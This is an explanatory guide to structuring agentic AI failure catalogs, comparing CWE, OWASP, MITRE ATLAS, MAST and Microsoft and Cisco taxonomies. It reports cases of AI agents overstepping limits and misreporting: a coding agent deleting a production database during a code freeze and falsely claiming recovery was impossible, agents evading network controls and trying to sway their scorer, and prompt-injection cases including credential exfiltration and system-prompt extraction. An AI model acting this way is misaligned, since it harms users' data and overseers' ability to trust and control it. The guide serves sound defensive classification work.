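# How to structure, revise and retire catalogs of agentic AI failure modes

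## What failure catalogs are for and where they came from

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and acts through tools, often with a memory and over many turns. An agent can compare flights, book one, pay for it and add the trip to a calendar, whereas a chatbot would just answer a question about flights. Any of those steps can go wrong, and the same mistakes recur in products developed independently. A catalog of agent failure modes is a published list of these recurring mistakes, each with an identifier and a definition. Companies, volunteer projects and university groups published several in 2025 and 2026. The best-established list of this kind for ordinary software is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which covers types of weakness in software and hardware and which the US non-profit MITRE has run in public since 2006.

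### Why people keep such lists

Publishers of failure catalogs most often say they want to create a shared vocabulary. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their faults, published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (Microsoft, 2026) describes the original goal of that taxonomy as "a shared vocabulary". The network company Cisco complained in *Evolving With Agentic Risk* that security teams and executives had lacked a common language for planning defenses. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Hamin (2026) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology stated the same aim for a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems.

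The phrase "excessive agency" shows why failure names need shared definitions. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer body known for its Top 10 lists, ranks it third among the risks of applications built on large language models, according to the OWASP (2026) announcement of the list. Cisco uses the phrase for an agent that acts beyond its authority, for instance by skipping an approval. In MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection of CWE entries for people who build or buy AI products, it is another name for CWE-250, the weakness of a program that runs with more privileges than it needs. These meanings overlap, but a developer told to fix "excessive agency" might trim permissions or add an approval step, depending on which definition they follow.

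Testers need the lists to know what they have covered. Microsoft told red teams to add its seven newest categories to their coverage matrix, a grid that matches types of failure with the tests that look for them. CWE's founders had a similar use in mind for software scanners. If one scanner reports 40 "input errors" and another reports 25 "injection flaws", nobody can tell which did better until both use the same names. OWASP's project leaders, who gathered records of 7,714 AI incidents according to ReversingLabs, also needed categories to sort them into before they could tell how often each type of incident occurred.

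Publishers differ on how buyers and auditors should use catalogs. MITRE lists product customers among the audiences for its AI selection, which they can use to ask development teams to meet minimum expectations for secure code. Cisco lists compliance review among the uses of its written definitions. Microsoft calls its taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". That caution seems right, because an auditor who ticks a box for every entry learns that a company has thought about each failure, which has some value, but learns little about how often the company's agents fail.

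### Six words that are easy to confuse

Writers on agent safety use "failure mode", "attack", "weakness", "vulnerability", "incident" and "harm" loosely. SQL injection, an old flaw in web software, is a good example for distinguishing these terms.

Suppose an online shop's program pastes whatever a customer types in the search box into a command in SQL, the language in which programs query databases. A search for "lamp" returns lamps, but if someone types a quotation mark followed by SQL that requests the customer table, the database runs that SQL as part of the command and returns the table.

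The weakness is the underlying condition, which here is that the program builds a database command from outside text without neutralizing the characters that have a special meaning in SQL. Many products share this weakness, and CWE lists it under a single number, CWE-89. A vulnerability is one exploitable instance of a weakness in a particular product, such as the search box in version 2.3 of this shop software. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists vulnerabilities so that users know what to patch. The attack is what the intruder does, which here is typing the quotation mark and the scrap of SQL. The failure mode is the recurring way the system goes wrong, in this case by executing data as if it were a command. An incident is a specific event, such as someone copying 40,000 customer records from one shop on March 4. The harm is what people suffer as a result, such as fraud on the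 customers' cards.

MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* ties these distinctions to what a reader can do about the problem. A patch to version 2.3 fixes one vulnerability, but if programmers learn to pass customer text to the database separately from the command, they remove the underlying weakness and prevent many later vulnerabilities. For this reason, MITRE keeps separate lists of vulnerabilities (CVE), weaknesses (CWE) and attackers' methods (the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification, or CAPEC).

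Agents fit the scheme poorly in two ways. First, an agent can fail without an attacker. In July 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing, and then wrongly reported that the deletion could not be reversed. Cisco classifies the case as excessive agency. It has a date, so it is an incident, and it did damage, but there was no attack. "Failure mode" is the broader term because it covers failures both with and without an attacker.

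The term "vulnerability" is also a problem. A CVE number identifies a discrete flaw that a vendor can fix, and NVIDIA argues that most attacks on AI models don't involve one. Anyone with unrestricted access to any model can try to poison it or extract its data, so a CVE number for one model would only restate a property of machine learning in general. This argument doesn't extend to the software around an agent. Microsoft counted 99 CVE records in 2025 for products built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

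Specialists also mix up these terms. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* calls OWASP's ten risks "failure modes", although some of OWASP's titles name vulnerabilities or kinds of abuse. In April 2026, the CWE team acknowledged in its notes to the AI selection that it still had difficulty distinguishing common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses.

### How CWE began

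CWE grew out of frustration with CVE, which by the early 2000s had given individual vulnerabilities common identifiers but left researchers without consistent names for the mistakes behind them. According to MITRE, people used different names for similar problems and gave familiar terms several meanings. Some descriptions covered the attack method or the consequence but omitted the condition that made the attack possible.

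MITRE started from cases. The Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers (PLOVER) sorted more than 1,500 CVE records into about 290 types of "weaknesses, faults, flaws, and related concepts". This let researchers group vulnerabilities in unrelated products as examples of the same mistake. MITRE then added other material, including the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms classification of software security errors and contributions from companies that sold code scanners. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the work at first.

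The first public draft of CWE appeared on the CVE website on March 15, 2006, and CWE got its own site that September. Version 1.0 followed in September 2008 with two views, which arranged the same entries differently for software developers and researchers. Version 5.0, which MITRE released on October 28, 2026, held 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The total of 1,477 entries is larger mainly because views and groupings are also numbered and counted as entries. PLOVER's 290 types were of mixed kinds, so the increase from 290 to 956 does not mean that the list simply tripled.

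Agent catalogs have mostly developed in the opposite direction, from expected failures toward observed cases. Microsoft based its first version on red teaming of its own agents, review by groups across the company, and interviews with outside practitioners. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* describes the method as failure mode and effects analysis, a technique from reliability engineering in which analysts go through a system and ask how each part could fail and what would follow. Microsoft applied it both to current agents and to ones it expected to see later. A year later, Microsoft described that version as "largely forward-looking" and reported that red teaming had since confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others. This was a reasonable way to start, because few agents were in wide use in April 2025 and there was probably no public collection of agent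 failures to sort as MITRE had sorted CVE records. But an entry in a young catalog may be a well-informed guess rather than a category based on observed vulnerabilities, as PLOVER's types were.

Failure catalogs also grew out of work on attacks. Microsoft published a list of failure modes for conventional AI systems in 2019. The next year it joined MITRE and 11 other organizations to produce the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which became MITRE ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, along with mitigations. MITRE now publishes both a catalog of weaknesses and a catalog of attacks that are relevant to agents.

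### Enumerations and ranked lists

CWE is an enumeration with no limit on length. Its editors try to name every type of weakness that matters, and the numbers are labels that don't indicate severity, so CWE-79 doesn't rank above or below CWE-502. A ranked list, such as an OWASP Top 10, has a fixed number of places, and its order shows priority. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's Top 10 lists exist to help practitioners "improve and prioritize" their security.

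MITRE publishes both a catalog of weaknesses, CWE, and a ranked list drawn from it, the Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses. The list ranks entries by how common and how severe they are. In January 2026 MITRE also published the weaknesses ranked 26 to 40, under the title "On the Cusp", and warned that these too were prevalent and severe enough to cause concern. The cutoff at 25 is a matter of convenience. Weaknesses below it still have their CWE numbers and pages, and analysts can still file vulnerabilities under them.

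If a Top 10 has no fuller enumeration underneath it, a risk that falls to eleventh place loses its entry even though the problem continues. An incident analyst with only ten labels will assign an eleventh kind of failure to the closest one, and no one will be able to see that the counts are wrong. The limit of ten also forces the editors to make each entry broad.

Positions in ranked lists also change between editions. Cisco's *Securing your AI installs using AI Defense* (2025) reproduces an earlier OWASP list for language-model applications, with improper output handling fifth and excessive agency sixth. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order, in which excessive agency is third, data and model poisoning is fifth, and improper output handling is tenth. An old report that mentions "OWASP number five" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives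 the year. People regularly use ranked lists as filing systems, which they do poorly, but the lists can still guide what a team should fix first or serve as a syllabus for new staff.

### The main agent catalogs

Microsoft's taxonomy comes closest to a plain list of agent failure modes. It separates security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also marks each failure as new with agents or already known from other AI. In session context contamination, a typical entry from version 2.0, an adversary plants data early in a long session, and the data biases the agent's later steps without any single step triggering a safety control.

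OWASP relied on hundreds of contributors and a board of expert reviewers for its agentic Top 10. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario say in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the risks are not theoretical, and in their launch post they name a case for six of the ten. They name none for the other four, including cascading failures and insecure communication between agents. The companion list for language-model applications only partly covers agents. The OWASP (2026) edition was the first in which the editors weighed the experts' ranking against incident records.

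MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is the academic catalog in this group. Mert Cemri and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2025 in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They read logs of multi-agent systems working on tasks such as programming and mathematics, and identified fourteen ways the systems failed with no attacker involved. They also tested whether different annotators gave the same log the same labels.

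CWE's AI view lists 17 weaknesses, but only four are specific to AI. The other thirteen, such as command injection and missing authorization, are general software weaknesses that often appear in AI products.

Cisco's framework and ATLAS are larger, though counts of their entries need to be read with care. Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* arranges entries by the attacker's objective and technique. OwnYourAI's *Revolutionizing AI Security* counts 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques in the first version, roughly matching Cisco's own rounded figures. In version 2, Cisco merged two objectives and added one for agents that go wrong without an attacker, which fits poorly in a scheme organized around attackers.

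ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, and by May 2026 the number of techniques had grown to roughly 101 (about 170 with sub-techniques), according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. The data file for version 2026.07, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), also labels each technique's maturity by whether it has worked only in research, in a realistic demonstration, or in real attacks.

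| Catalog | Publisher | Kind of entry | Number of entries | Version | Evidence base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems | Microsoft | Failure modes, split into safety and security | Seven categories added to the v1.0 list | 2.0 (June 2026) | Interviews and threat modeling for v1.0; twelve months of red teaming for v2.0 |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Security risks | 10 | First edition (December 2025) | Expert judgment and review; Sotiropoulos and colleagues name cases for six entries |
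| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP | Ranked security risks | 10 | 2026 edition (August 2026) | Practitioners' ranking, weighed against incident records |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Adversary tactics and techniques | 16 tactics; about 170 techniques and sub-techniques in the May 2026 release, by CyberDefenders' count | 2026.07 | Case studies; a maturity label on each technique |
| MAST | Cemri and colleagues | Failure modes of multi-agent systems, no attacker needed | 14, in three groups | 2025 paper | Human annotation of agent logs |
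| CWE-1448, the AI view | MITRE | Weaknesses | 17, four of them specific to AI | CWE 4.20 (April 2026) | The CWE team's selection, mostly of general software weaknesses |
| Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework | Cisco | Objectives, techniques and subtechniques | 19, 40 and 112 in v1, by OwnYourAI's count; v2 adds three techniques and eight subtechniques for agents | 2 (2026) | Company researchers' judgment, with incidents as illustrations |

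## Deciding what one entry describes: cause, attack, event or harm

The main agent catalogs differ first in what an entry describes. A CWE entry describes a condition in a product, an ATLAS entry describes something an attacker does, and a MAST entry describes a way a run goes wrong. An editor has to choose among these before writing any definitions. If a list mixes them, several entries will correctly describe the same case.

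*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this sort. A developer asks a coding agent to summarize the recent issues on a GitHub project and update the documentation. The body of one issue contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them. It reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outside address and deletes the project's version history. Because the agent runs with the developer's privileges, each step is an ordinary local action, and the logs show only tool calls that look legitimate.

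The same paper lists nine "failure modes" for agents, and at least two fit this case. The case counts as indirect prompt injection because hostile content steered the agent's planning, and as tool misuse because the agent used its tools in ways that violated their purpose. If nobody could revoke the agent's access afterwards, it is also a governance failure. Prompt injection is an attack, tool misuse is an event, and a governance failure is a shortcoming of the organization that runs the agent.

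Chen and colleagues state that their classes overlap. This does little harm for their purpose, because they wanted to find gaps in a body of 50 papers and also sorted the papers on five other dimensions, such as the phase of development and the type of evidence. Overlap does more harm in an incident database. Three analysts could all follow the definitions and still file the GitHub case under three different entries, so the count for each entry would depend on who filed the cases.

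An editor can catch much of this before publication by checking whether two entries could apply to the same run without either being a special case of the other. If they could, either the entries describe different kinds of thing or the run contains two separate failures, and the definitions should make clear which.

### What the critics of the 1990s found

Software security researchers faced the same problem thirty years ago. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) collected 50 documented flaws, mostly in operating systems, and classified each one by how it entered the system, when it entered, and where in the system it was.

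They did this because they thought a taxonomy is never neutral. It "implicitly embodies a theory" of the things it sorts, so its makers should decide which questions they want answered and then build categories to match. For example, they separated accidental flaws from deliberate ones because the remedies differ. More code review and testing should help if most flaws are accidents, but if programmers plant the worst ones on purpose, a company would do better to hire more trustworthy programmers and spend more on penetration testing.

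Engineering and computing groups already disagreed on the terms for these kinds. Landwehr and colleagues quoted a glossary from the engineering body IEEE, in which a person's error puts a fault into a program and the fault may produce a failure. A working group of the computing federation IFIP instead used "error" for something a fault causes, which may then lead to a failure.

Their own list also mixed different kinds of things, with viruses and Trojan horses next to validation errors among the thirteen categories under "how it entered". *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, a later paper on tools for finding flaws, repeats an objection from Howard, an earlier critic, that if a system has a virus, the flaw is the underlying defect and not the virus.

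Howard's objection is correct for a list of flaws, but the defect can be hard to name. Landwehr's team noticed that any system that lets its users run unapproved programs is open to Trojan horses. They thought this was plainly a flaw in an air traffic control system, but that it would be ridiculous for a personal computer to stop its owner from installing programs. Similarly, an agent that reads outside text and acts on it is open to prompt injection, but doing this is often the agent's job. Whether it counts as a weakness depends on what the product is supposed to do, and a catalog entry has to state that.

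Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, applied the stricter standard that a taxonomy should classify each thing uniquely, as zoologists do when they always put two animals of the same species into the same groups. The same software flaw can fall into different classes without anyone making a mistake, because its class depends on the classifier's viewpoint and on the level of the system under study.

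For example, in an old type of flaw, a user asks a privileged program to write to a file. The program checks that the user may write to the file with that name, then opens it. Between these steps, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file, so the program overwrites the passwords. The classes below come from Landwehr's scheme and from the Protection Analysis project, a study of operating system errors at the University of Southern California in the 1970s.

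1. A programmer looking at the privileged program sees a validation error. The program did check its input, but at the wrong moment, and Landwehr's definition of a validation error includes misplaced checks.
2. An operating system designer sees two processes acting on a shared object in an unsafe order. Landwehr's scheme calls this a serialization error.
3. A file system specialist sees one object with two names, which is called aliasing. The Protection Analysis project put aliasing under naming errors, whereas Landwehr's team put it under serialization.
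4. A manager who wants to know when the flaw arose has to look at the specification. If it told programmers to check first and open later, the flaw belongs to the design. If the code departed from the specification, or nobody can tell, Landwehr's rule assigns the flaw to the source code.

None of these people is wrong. Landwehr's team handled the overlap with tie-breaking rules, such as classifying most flaws of this type under serialization and using validation only when timing plays no part. Such a rule gives repeatable answers as long as every coder knows it. Some rules were adopted for convenience, and the team separated failures to check a user's identity from other validation errors simply because the identity failures were so numerous.

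Aslam, Krsul and Spafford (1996) tried another remedy by publishing their sorting criteria along with their classes of faults in the Unix operating system. Bishop stopped assigning each case a single class in *Tree Approach to Vulnerability Classification* (2006), written with Engle, Whalen and colleagues. The paper sorts vulnerabilities by the conditions that must hold for them to exist, so one vulnerability can belong to several classes without ambiguity.

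The password file case has at least three such conditions. The program checks and opens the file in separate steps, another process can change what the name refers to in between, and the program has privileges that the user lacks. All three are true together, so a coder doesn't have to pick one, and a developer can stop the attack by removing any one of them. Listing conditions also suits agents well. In the GitHub case, the agent read text from strangers, held the developer's credentials and could send data anywhere, and a developer could fix any of those.

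### CWE's entries for AI

CWE chose conditions as its unit, and its AI view shows how far that choice stretches. The 17 weaknesses in the view, CWE-1448, were just under 2 percent of the 944 that CWE listed in April 2026. These are the four that are specific to AI:

- CWE-1039 covers a product that uses machine learning to recognize things such as images or sounds, but does not detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to make it recognize something else.
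- CWE-1426 covers a product that calls a generative model, whose output nobody can directly control, and does not adequately check that output against the intended security, content or privacy policy.
- CWE-1427 covers a product that builds prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to tell a user's input from the developer's directives.
- CWE-1434 covers a model that someone has configured with settings that produce an unacceptably high rate of wrong or unexpected output. According to the CWE Program, it joined the list in September 2025.

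MITRE also puts the last three in the view's group of general software weaknesses, so even the line between AI weaknesses and ordinary ones is blurred. The page for that group, *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, advises analysts to ask whether a weakness is unique to AI or just happens to appear in AI software. If an agent's file tool accepts any path and lets the model read outside its folder, the weakness is path traversal (CWE-22), just as it would be if a person had typed the path.

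All four AI entries describe something about a product, but CWE-1427 lists "prompt injection", which is an attack, as an alternative name. To separate the weakness from the attack, the guidance on CWE's page for the entry, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, limits its use to cases where the product assembled the prompt badly. The root cause may be a different weakness if the product drew on a third party that it should not have trusted, as can happen with indirect prompt injection, or if the case is a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its own restrictions).

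By mid-November 2026, 29 CVE records cited CWE-1427, and two of the newest show how hard it is to decide what one entry describes. In one, logged-in users of a monitoring product could get its chat assistant to reveal its hidden system prompt by telling it to ignore its rules. That record cites only CWE-1427. The other describes a flaw in a DeepSeek-Reasonix function that handles documents for the product's memory. The vulnerability database VulDB filed it under both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. Both records describe prompt injection, but a developer would fix the two flaws in different places.

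MITRE still finds attacks and weaknesses hard to separate. It notes that the CWE working group on AI has discussed the problem many times and that much recent research has concentrated on attacks. The paper counts in Chen and colleagues are roughly consistent with this, since their 50 papers include 11 on attacks and 10 benchmarks, but only 3 audits and 2 papers on operations. A cataloger who works from this literature will find plenty of material on how to attack an agent and much less on the weaknesses it had before the attack.

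### Whether CWE can describe an agent that has no bug

A draft note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, argues that CWE has no terms for failures that occur without a defect in the code, and proposes six new classes to cover them.

MITRE takes a broader view of what CWE covers. Its editors write that most weaknesses describe insecure "behavior", and that for CWE it does not matter whether the behavior comes from design, code, configuration or, as in AI, data. AI researchers often stress that conventional programs can keep instructions ("control") separate from the material they work on ("data"), whereas a language model receives both as text. The editors think this difference matters less for CWE than AI researchers suppose, because an entry can describe the insecure behavior in either case.

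The existing entries support MITRE on the principle. A bad setting is enough to cause CWE-1434, even if no line of code is faulty. The page for CWE-1427 lists training as a stage when the weakness can arise. CWE 5.0, released in October 2026, also lets editors record phases of AI development in an entry, since these often don't match the phases of ordinary software development.

The Cloud Security Alliance has a stronger argument about coverage. CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 both describe faults in the product around the model, which either failed to check the output or built the prompt badly. Suppose an agent with suitable permissions and a sound prompt gradually replaces its assigned goal with another over a long session. Cisco has a category for this, goal drift. An analyst could stretch CWE-1426 to fit by arguing that a stricter check would have caught the change. But that is true of almost any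 agent failure, so a developer would learn very little from an entry that broad.

CWE version 5.0 added 16 weaknesses, but MITRE's list of changes shows no new member in the group of AI-specific weaknesses. The editors did revise the notes on maintenance and research gaps in CWE-1426, so they are still working on that entry.

The two positions are compatible because MITRE is describing what CWE may include, and the Cloud Security Alliance is complaining about what it includes now. New classes would help if each described a condition that a reviewer could look for before the agent fails, such as a stop instruction that appears only in the prompt and is not enforced elsewhere in the system. A class that only describes the agent doing something it shouldn't have would be an event, and adding it would make CWE mix events with conditions.

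### Separate axes for cause, event and impact

A catalog can record several kinds, each in its own field, instead of choosing one. Banks have long done this for operational losses, and *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) adapts their method to agents. A cause is the technical vulnerability, failed control or outside trigger that starts the sequence. An event is the observable moment when the agent acts wrongly or fails to act. An impact is the consequence for the business, such as a financial loss or a breach of regulations.

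An incident can have any number of causes but only one primary event, so that nobody counts a loss twice. Coders record every material impact. Politano starts from OWASP's ten risks for agentic applications and treats them all as causes, including rogue agents, which sounds more like an event.

In one of Politano's examples, a customer gets a large refund from a service agent by exploiting weak identity checks. The cause is the failure to demand proof of identity in proportion to the sum, the event is external fraud, and the impact is the money lost, along with possible disputes with customers. Engineers and security staff are responsible for the cause, and the business line is responsible for the event. Politano argues that listing "prompt injection" in a risk register hides what a bank should worry about, which is an unauthorized payment, whatever its cause. That argument is convincing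 for a bank's risk officer, but a developer would find "unauthorized payment" of little use because it doesn't identify what to fix.

The fields are harder to keep apart than the scheme suggests. Politano gives coders a rule for choosing between "unauthorized execution" and "autonomous policy violation". The event is unauthorized execution if hostile input redirected the agent, and autonomous policy violation if the agent overstepped without outside manipulation. But an agent that wires money to the wrong account does the same thing in both cases, so the rule makes the event field depend on the cause. The refund example is also hard to classify, because an outsider deceived the agent into executing a transaction without proper authorization, and "unauthorized execution" seems to fit as well as "external fraud".

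Cisco separates agents that drift on their own from agents that someone pushed, because the defenses differ. Landwehr's team similarly separated accidents from sabotage. The distinction is worth recording, and a catalog could add a field for whether something outside the agent triggered the event, with the values "yes", "no" and "unknown". The event field would then only have to describe what the agent did.

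The rule of one event per incident can also leave out useful information. Cisco describes an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026, in which agents running with reduced safeguards coordinated through an unauthorized message board, got around network controls and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent reviewers found that many of the agents recognized that this was out of bounds but kept looking for ways to influence the program that scored their test. Cisco categorizes the incident as both reward hacking, which explains what the agents were after, and excessive agency, which describes what they did to get it. A coder limited to one category would have to leave out either the agents' goal or their actions.

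The larger drawback is the extra work. Landwehr's team asked three questions about each of their 50 flaws, so they had 150 decisions to make instead of the 50 that a single list would have needed. Their scheme had 13 categories for how a flaw entered, 5 for when and 11 for where. That makes 715 possible combinations, nearly all of which had to stay empty with only 50 flaws. The team marked uncertain assignments with a question mark and left some fields blank. They warned that breaches usually have several causes and that an assignment can rest on fine distinctions. Politano also concedes that complex incidents require judgment.

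In return, readers can compare the fields. Landwehr and colleagues assigned 22 of the 50 flaws they studied to requirements or design and 15 to source code, and plotted when the flaws arose against their type. A cluster of validation errors at the design stage, for instance, would suggest putting more effort into specifying checks early. They drew no such conclusion from their own data because they had picked the cases for variety, not as a representative sample.

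In a new agent catalog, it is probably best for each numbered entry to describe an event. An analyst can often see from the record of a run that an agent deleted a database or paid the wrong person, while the cause may take weeks to establish and the impact may change. Causes and impacts can then be fields on the incident record, which coders can fill in later or mark unknown. This keeps most of the benefit of separate axes without requiring coders to make every decision at once. It depends on good logs, since in the GitHub case the tool calls alone showed little sign that anything was wrong.

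Editors should also keep the description of each case as well as its codes. The Protection Analysis project recorded more than 100 errors and regrouped its ten categories into four. It never published its database, which no longer exists, so nobody can re-sort those errors under a better scheme.

### One incident coded in full

A July 2025 case reported by Cisco illustrates what classifying an incident involves. A coding agent deleted a production database during a code freeze and then wrongly reported that the deletion could not be undone. In Cisco's account, there was no attacker and no exploit.

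The outside trigger field is the easiest to fill in, because there was no outside trigger. If the agent had deleted the data because of instructions in a poisoned document, Cisco would have filed the case under goal hijacking.

The cause is harder to classify. Since there was no exploit, the agent must have had access that allowed it to delete the database. It did not need that access during a code freeze, which suggests CWE-250 (running with more privileges than necessary). CWE-1426 is also possible, because the product carried out a command from a model and no check stopped it. But its definition refers to a security, content or privacy policy, and coders could disagree over whether a code freeze is one. CWE-862 (missing authorization) would apply if the product never checked whether the agent was allowed to delete data, which is unclear from Cisco's account. None of these explains why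 the model disregarded its instructions. That part of the cause is unknown, and coders should record it as such instead of choosing the nearest label.

The primary event is the deletion. Under Politano's rule it is an autonomous policy violation, and Cisco calls it excessive agency, a term that other catalogs define differently. The false report about the rollback is a separate failure that could have done further damage, because a user who believed it might have given up on recovering the data. A scheme that allows only one event can record the false report only in the free text.

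The impact is the loss of production data, at least for a time. A coder would still need to find out how much data was lost, for how long, and how the loss harmed the people who depended on the data.

| Field | Code | Confidence | Still to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside trigger | None | High, on Cisco's account | Nothing |
| Cause: access | CWE-250, unnecessary privileges | Probable | Which permissions the agent had, and why |
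| Cause: missing check | CWE-1426, unvalidated AI output | Possible | Whether a code freeze counts as a policy under the entry |
| Cause: model behavior | Unknown | None | Why the model disregarded its instructions |
| Primary event | Autonomous policy violation (Politano); excessive agency (Cisco) | High | Nothing |
| Second event | False report that recovery was impossible | High | Whether the catalog allows a second event |
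| Impact | Loss of production data | High that it occurred, low on its extent | Amount, duration and cost |

The separate fields matter most if the company later restores the data. Under Cisco's labeling rules, a verified rollback that fully restores the intended state may clear the outcome label, but the violation of the agent's authority stays on record. A coder would therefore revise the impact field and leave the event field unchanged. If the catalog had a single entry called "destructive data loss", the coder would have to decide whether a reversed deletion still belonged there, and an agent that ignored a code freeze might go uncounted because a backup worked.

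## Setting levels of detail

Entries that describe the same kind of thing can still differ in how general they are. The coding agent that deleted a production database during a code freeze is an example. An analyst could accurately describe that event as exceeding authority, as destroying data without permission, or as running a delete command against a live database after the user had frozen all changes. If a catalog lists all three descriptions side by side, one analyst will pick the broad entry and another the narrow one, and the counts for both entries will be too low.

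CWE assigns every weakness one of four levels of abstraction and specifies which levels analysts should use for real cases. OWASP's agentic Top 10 has a single level, and its entries vary a good deal in breadth.

### CWE's four levels

The levels are defined using terms from MITRE's *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory*. A behavior is something a product does, such as verifying a user's identity. A resource is something the product works on, such as a file or a block of memory. A property is a security-relevant characteristic of a behavior or resource, such as input being external and not yet checked. Behavior, resource, property, technology and programming language are the five dimensions. An entry fixes a dimension when it names a particular one, such as a specific behavior or programming language.

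MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines the levels roughly by how many dimensions an entry fixes:

- A pillar is as abstract as a weakness can get. Incorrect Calculation (CWE-682) names a mistake but leaves open where it happens and what it affects.
- A class fixes one or two of behavior, property and resource, and usually applies to any language or technology. Uncontrolled Resource Consumption (CWE-400) names a behavior but covers every type of resource.
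- A base fixes two or three of the five dimensions, with enough detail to suggest how to detect and prevent the weakness. Use of Externally-Controlled Format String (CWE-134) names a behavior (use), a resource (a format string) and a property (outside control).
- A variant fixes three to five dimensions and usually belongs to one language or technology. Use of sizeof() on a Pointer Type (CWE-467) can only occur in languages that have pointers.

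Suppose a website's calculator passes whatever a visitor types to eval, a function that runs text as code. A visitor who types "2+2" gets 4, but could also get a list of the server's files by typing a command for it. Four CWE entries, which together form a full branch, describe this flaw.

| Level | Entry | What goes wrong | What the entry adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | CWE-707, Improper Neutralization | The product doesn't make sure that data is safe before using it or passing it on | The general mistake |
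| Class | CWE-74, Injection | The product builds a command or other structure from outside input, and the input changes its meaning | The data goes into something that another component interprets |
| Base | CWE-94, Code Injection | The structure is program code | The type of resource |
| Variant | CWE-95, Eval Injection | The code goes to a function such as eval, which runs it at once | The language feature |

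SQL injection (CWE-89) is another base weakness under the same class. A developer who knows only that the calculator has an "improper neutralization" problem would have to inspect every place where the program handles data. If they know the problem is CWE-95, they can search the code for calls to eval.

The number of dimensions an entry fixes doesn't settle its level, because the ranges overlap. MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance* also gives slightly different ranges from the glossary, with one or two dimensions for a pillar and exactly two for a class. An entry that fixes two dimensions could therefore be a pillar, a class or a base. For example, MITRE tagged the pillar Improper Access Control with both a behavior and a property in its test data for the new Dimensions field in version 5.0. A more useful test, taken from the definition of a base, is whether the entry has enough detail to work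 out a specific way to detect and prevent the problem.

MITRE has often changed the levels of CWE entries. In version 4.0, it turned 10 classes into pillars and 12 into bases, and it turned 18 bases into classes and 24 into variants. Three of the four entries in the calculator branch changed level in that release: CWE-707 and CWE-94, which had been classes, and CWE-95, which had been a base.

The labels also don't correspond to steps in the tree. According to Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE 1000*, a practitioner's guide, branches are four to six steps deep. One reason is that a class can have another class as its parent, as Command Injection (CWE-77) does under CWE-74. An editor of an agent catalog can therefore label entries by level without adding empty ones to make every branch the same length.

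### Chains, composites, views and groupings

Some vulnerabilities need more than one weakness. In a chain, one weakness creates the conditions for the next. For example, an image program might multiply width by height by four bytes per pixel to calculate how much memory to reserve. An image 32,768 pixels wide and 32,768 pixels high needs 4,294,967,296 bytes, which is one more than the largest number that fits in 32 bits, so the result wraps around to zero. The program reserves almost no memory and then copies the whole image into it, overwriting whatever comes after. The integer overflow (CWE-190) leads to the buffer overflow (CWE-120). This happens so often that MITRE gave the chain its own number, CWE-680.

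A composite requires several weaknesses to be present at the same time. MITRE's example is symlink following (CWE-61), in which an attacker swaps a file for a link, much as in the password file case. The attack requires a predictable file name, loose permissions and a gap in timing, so a developer can stop it by removing any one of them. The GitHub case in Chen and colleagues also required three conditions to hold.

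MITRE also warns of "loose composites", which people think of as one weakness but which are really several under a single name. One example is "insecure temporary file", where the problem could be the file's permissions, a race between two programs, or something else. MITRE says the term "loose composite" was more common in CWE's early years, but such entries are an easy mistake to make in any young catalog.

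CWE also has entries called views, which select or arrange existing entries for an audience. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* describes the main ones. The research view (CWE-1000) contains every weakness in a deep tree under ten pillars, and suits someone searching from the top for an unusual weakness. The developer view (CWE-699) arranges about 400 weaknesses in two levels. The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's collection of CVE records, has a view of about 130 common weaknesses (CWE-1003). MITRE's *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities* describes that view as incomplete by design, so that it is "easier for humans to use".

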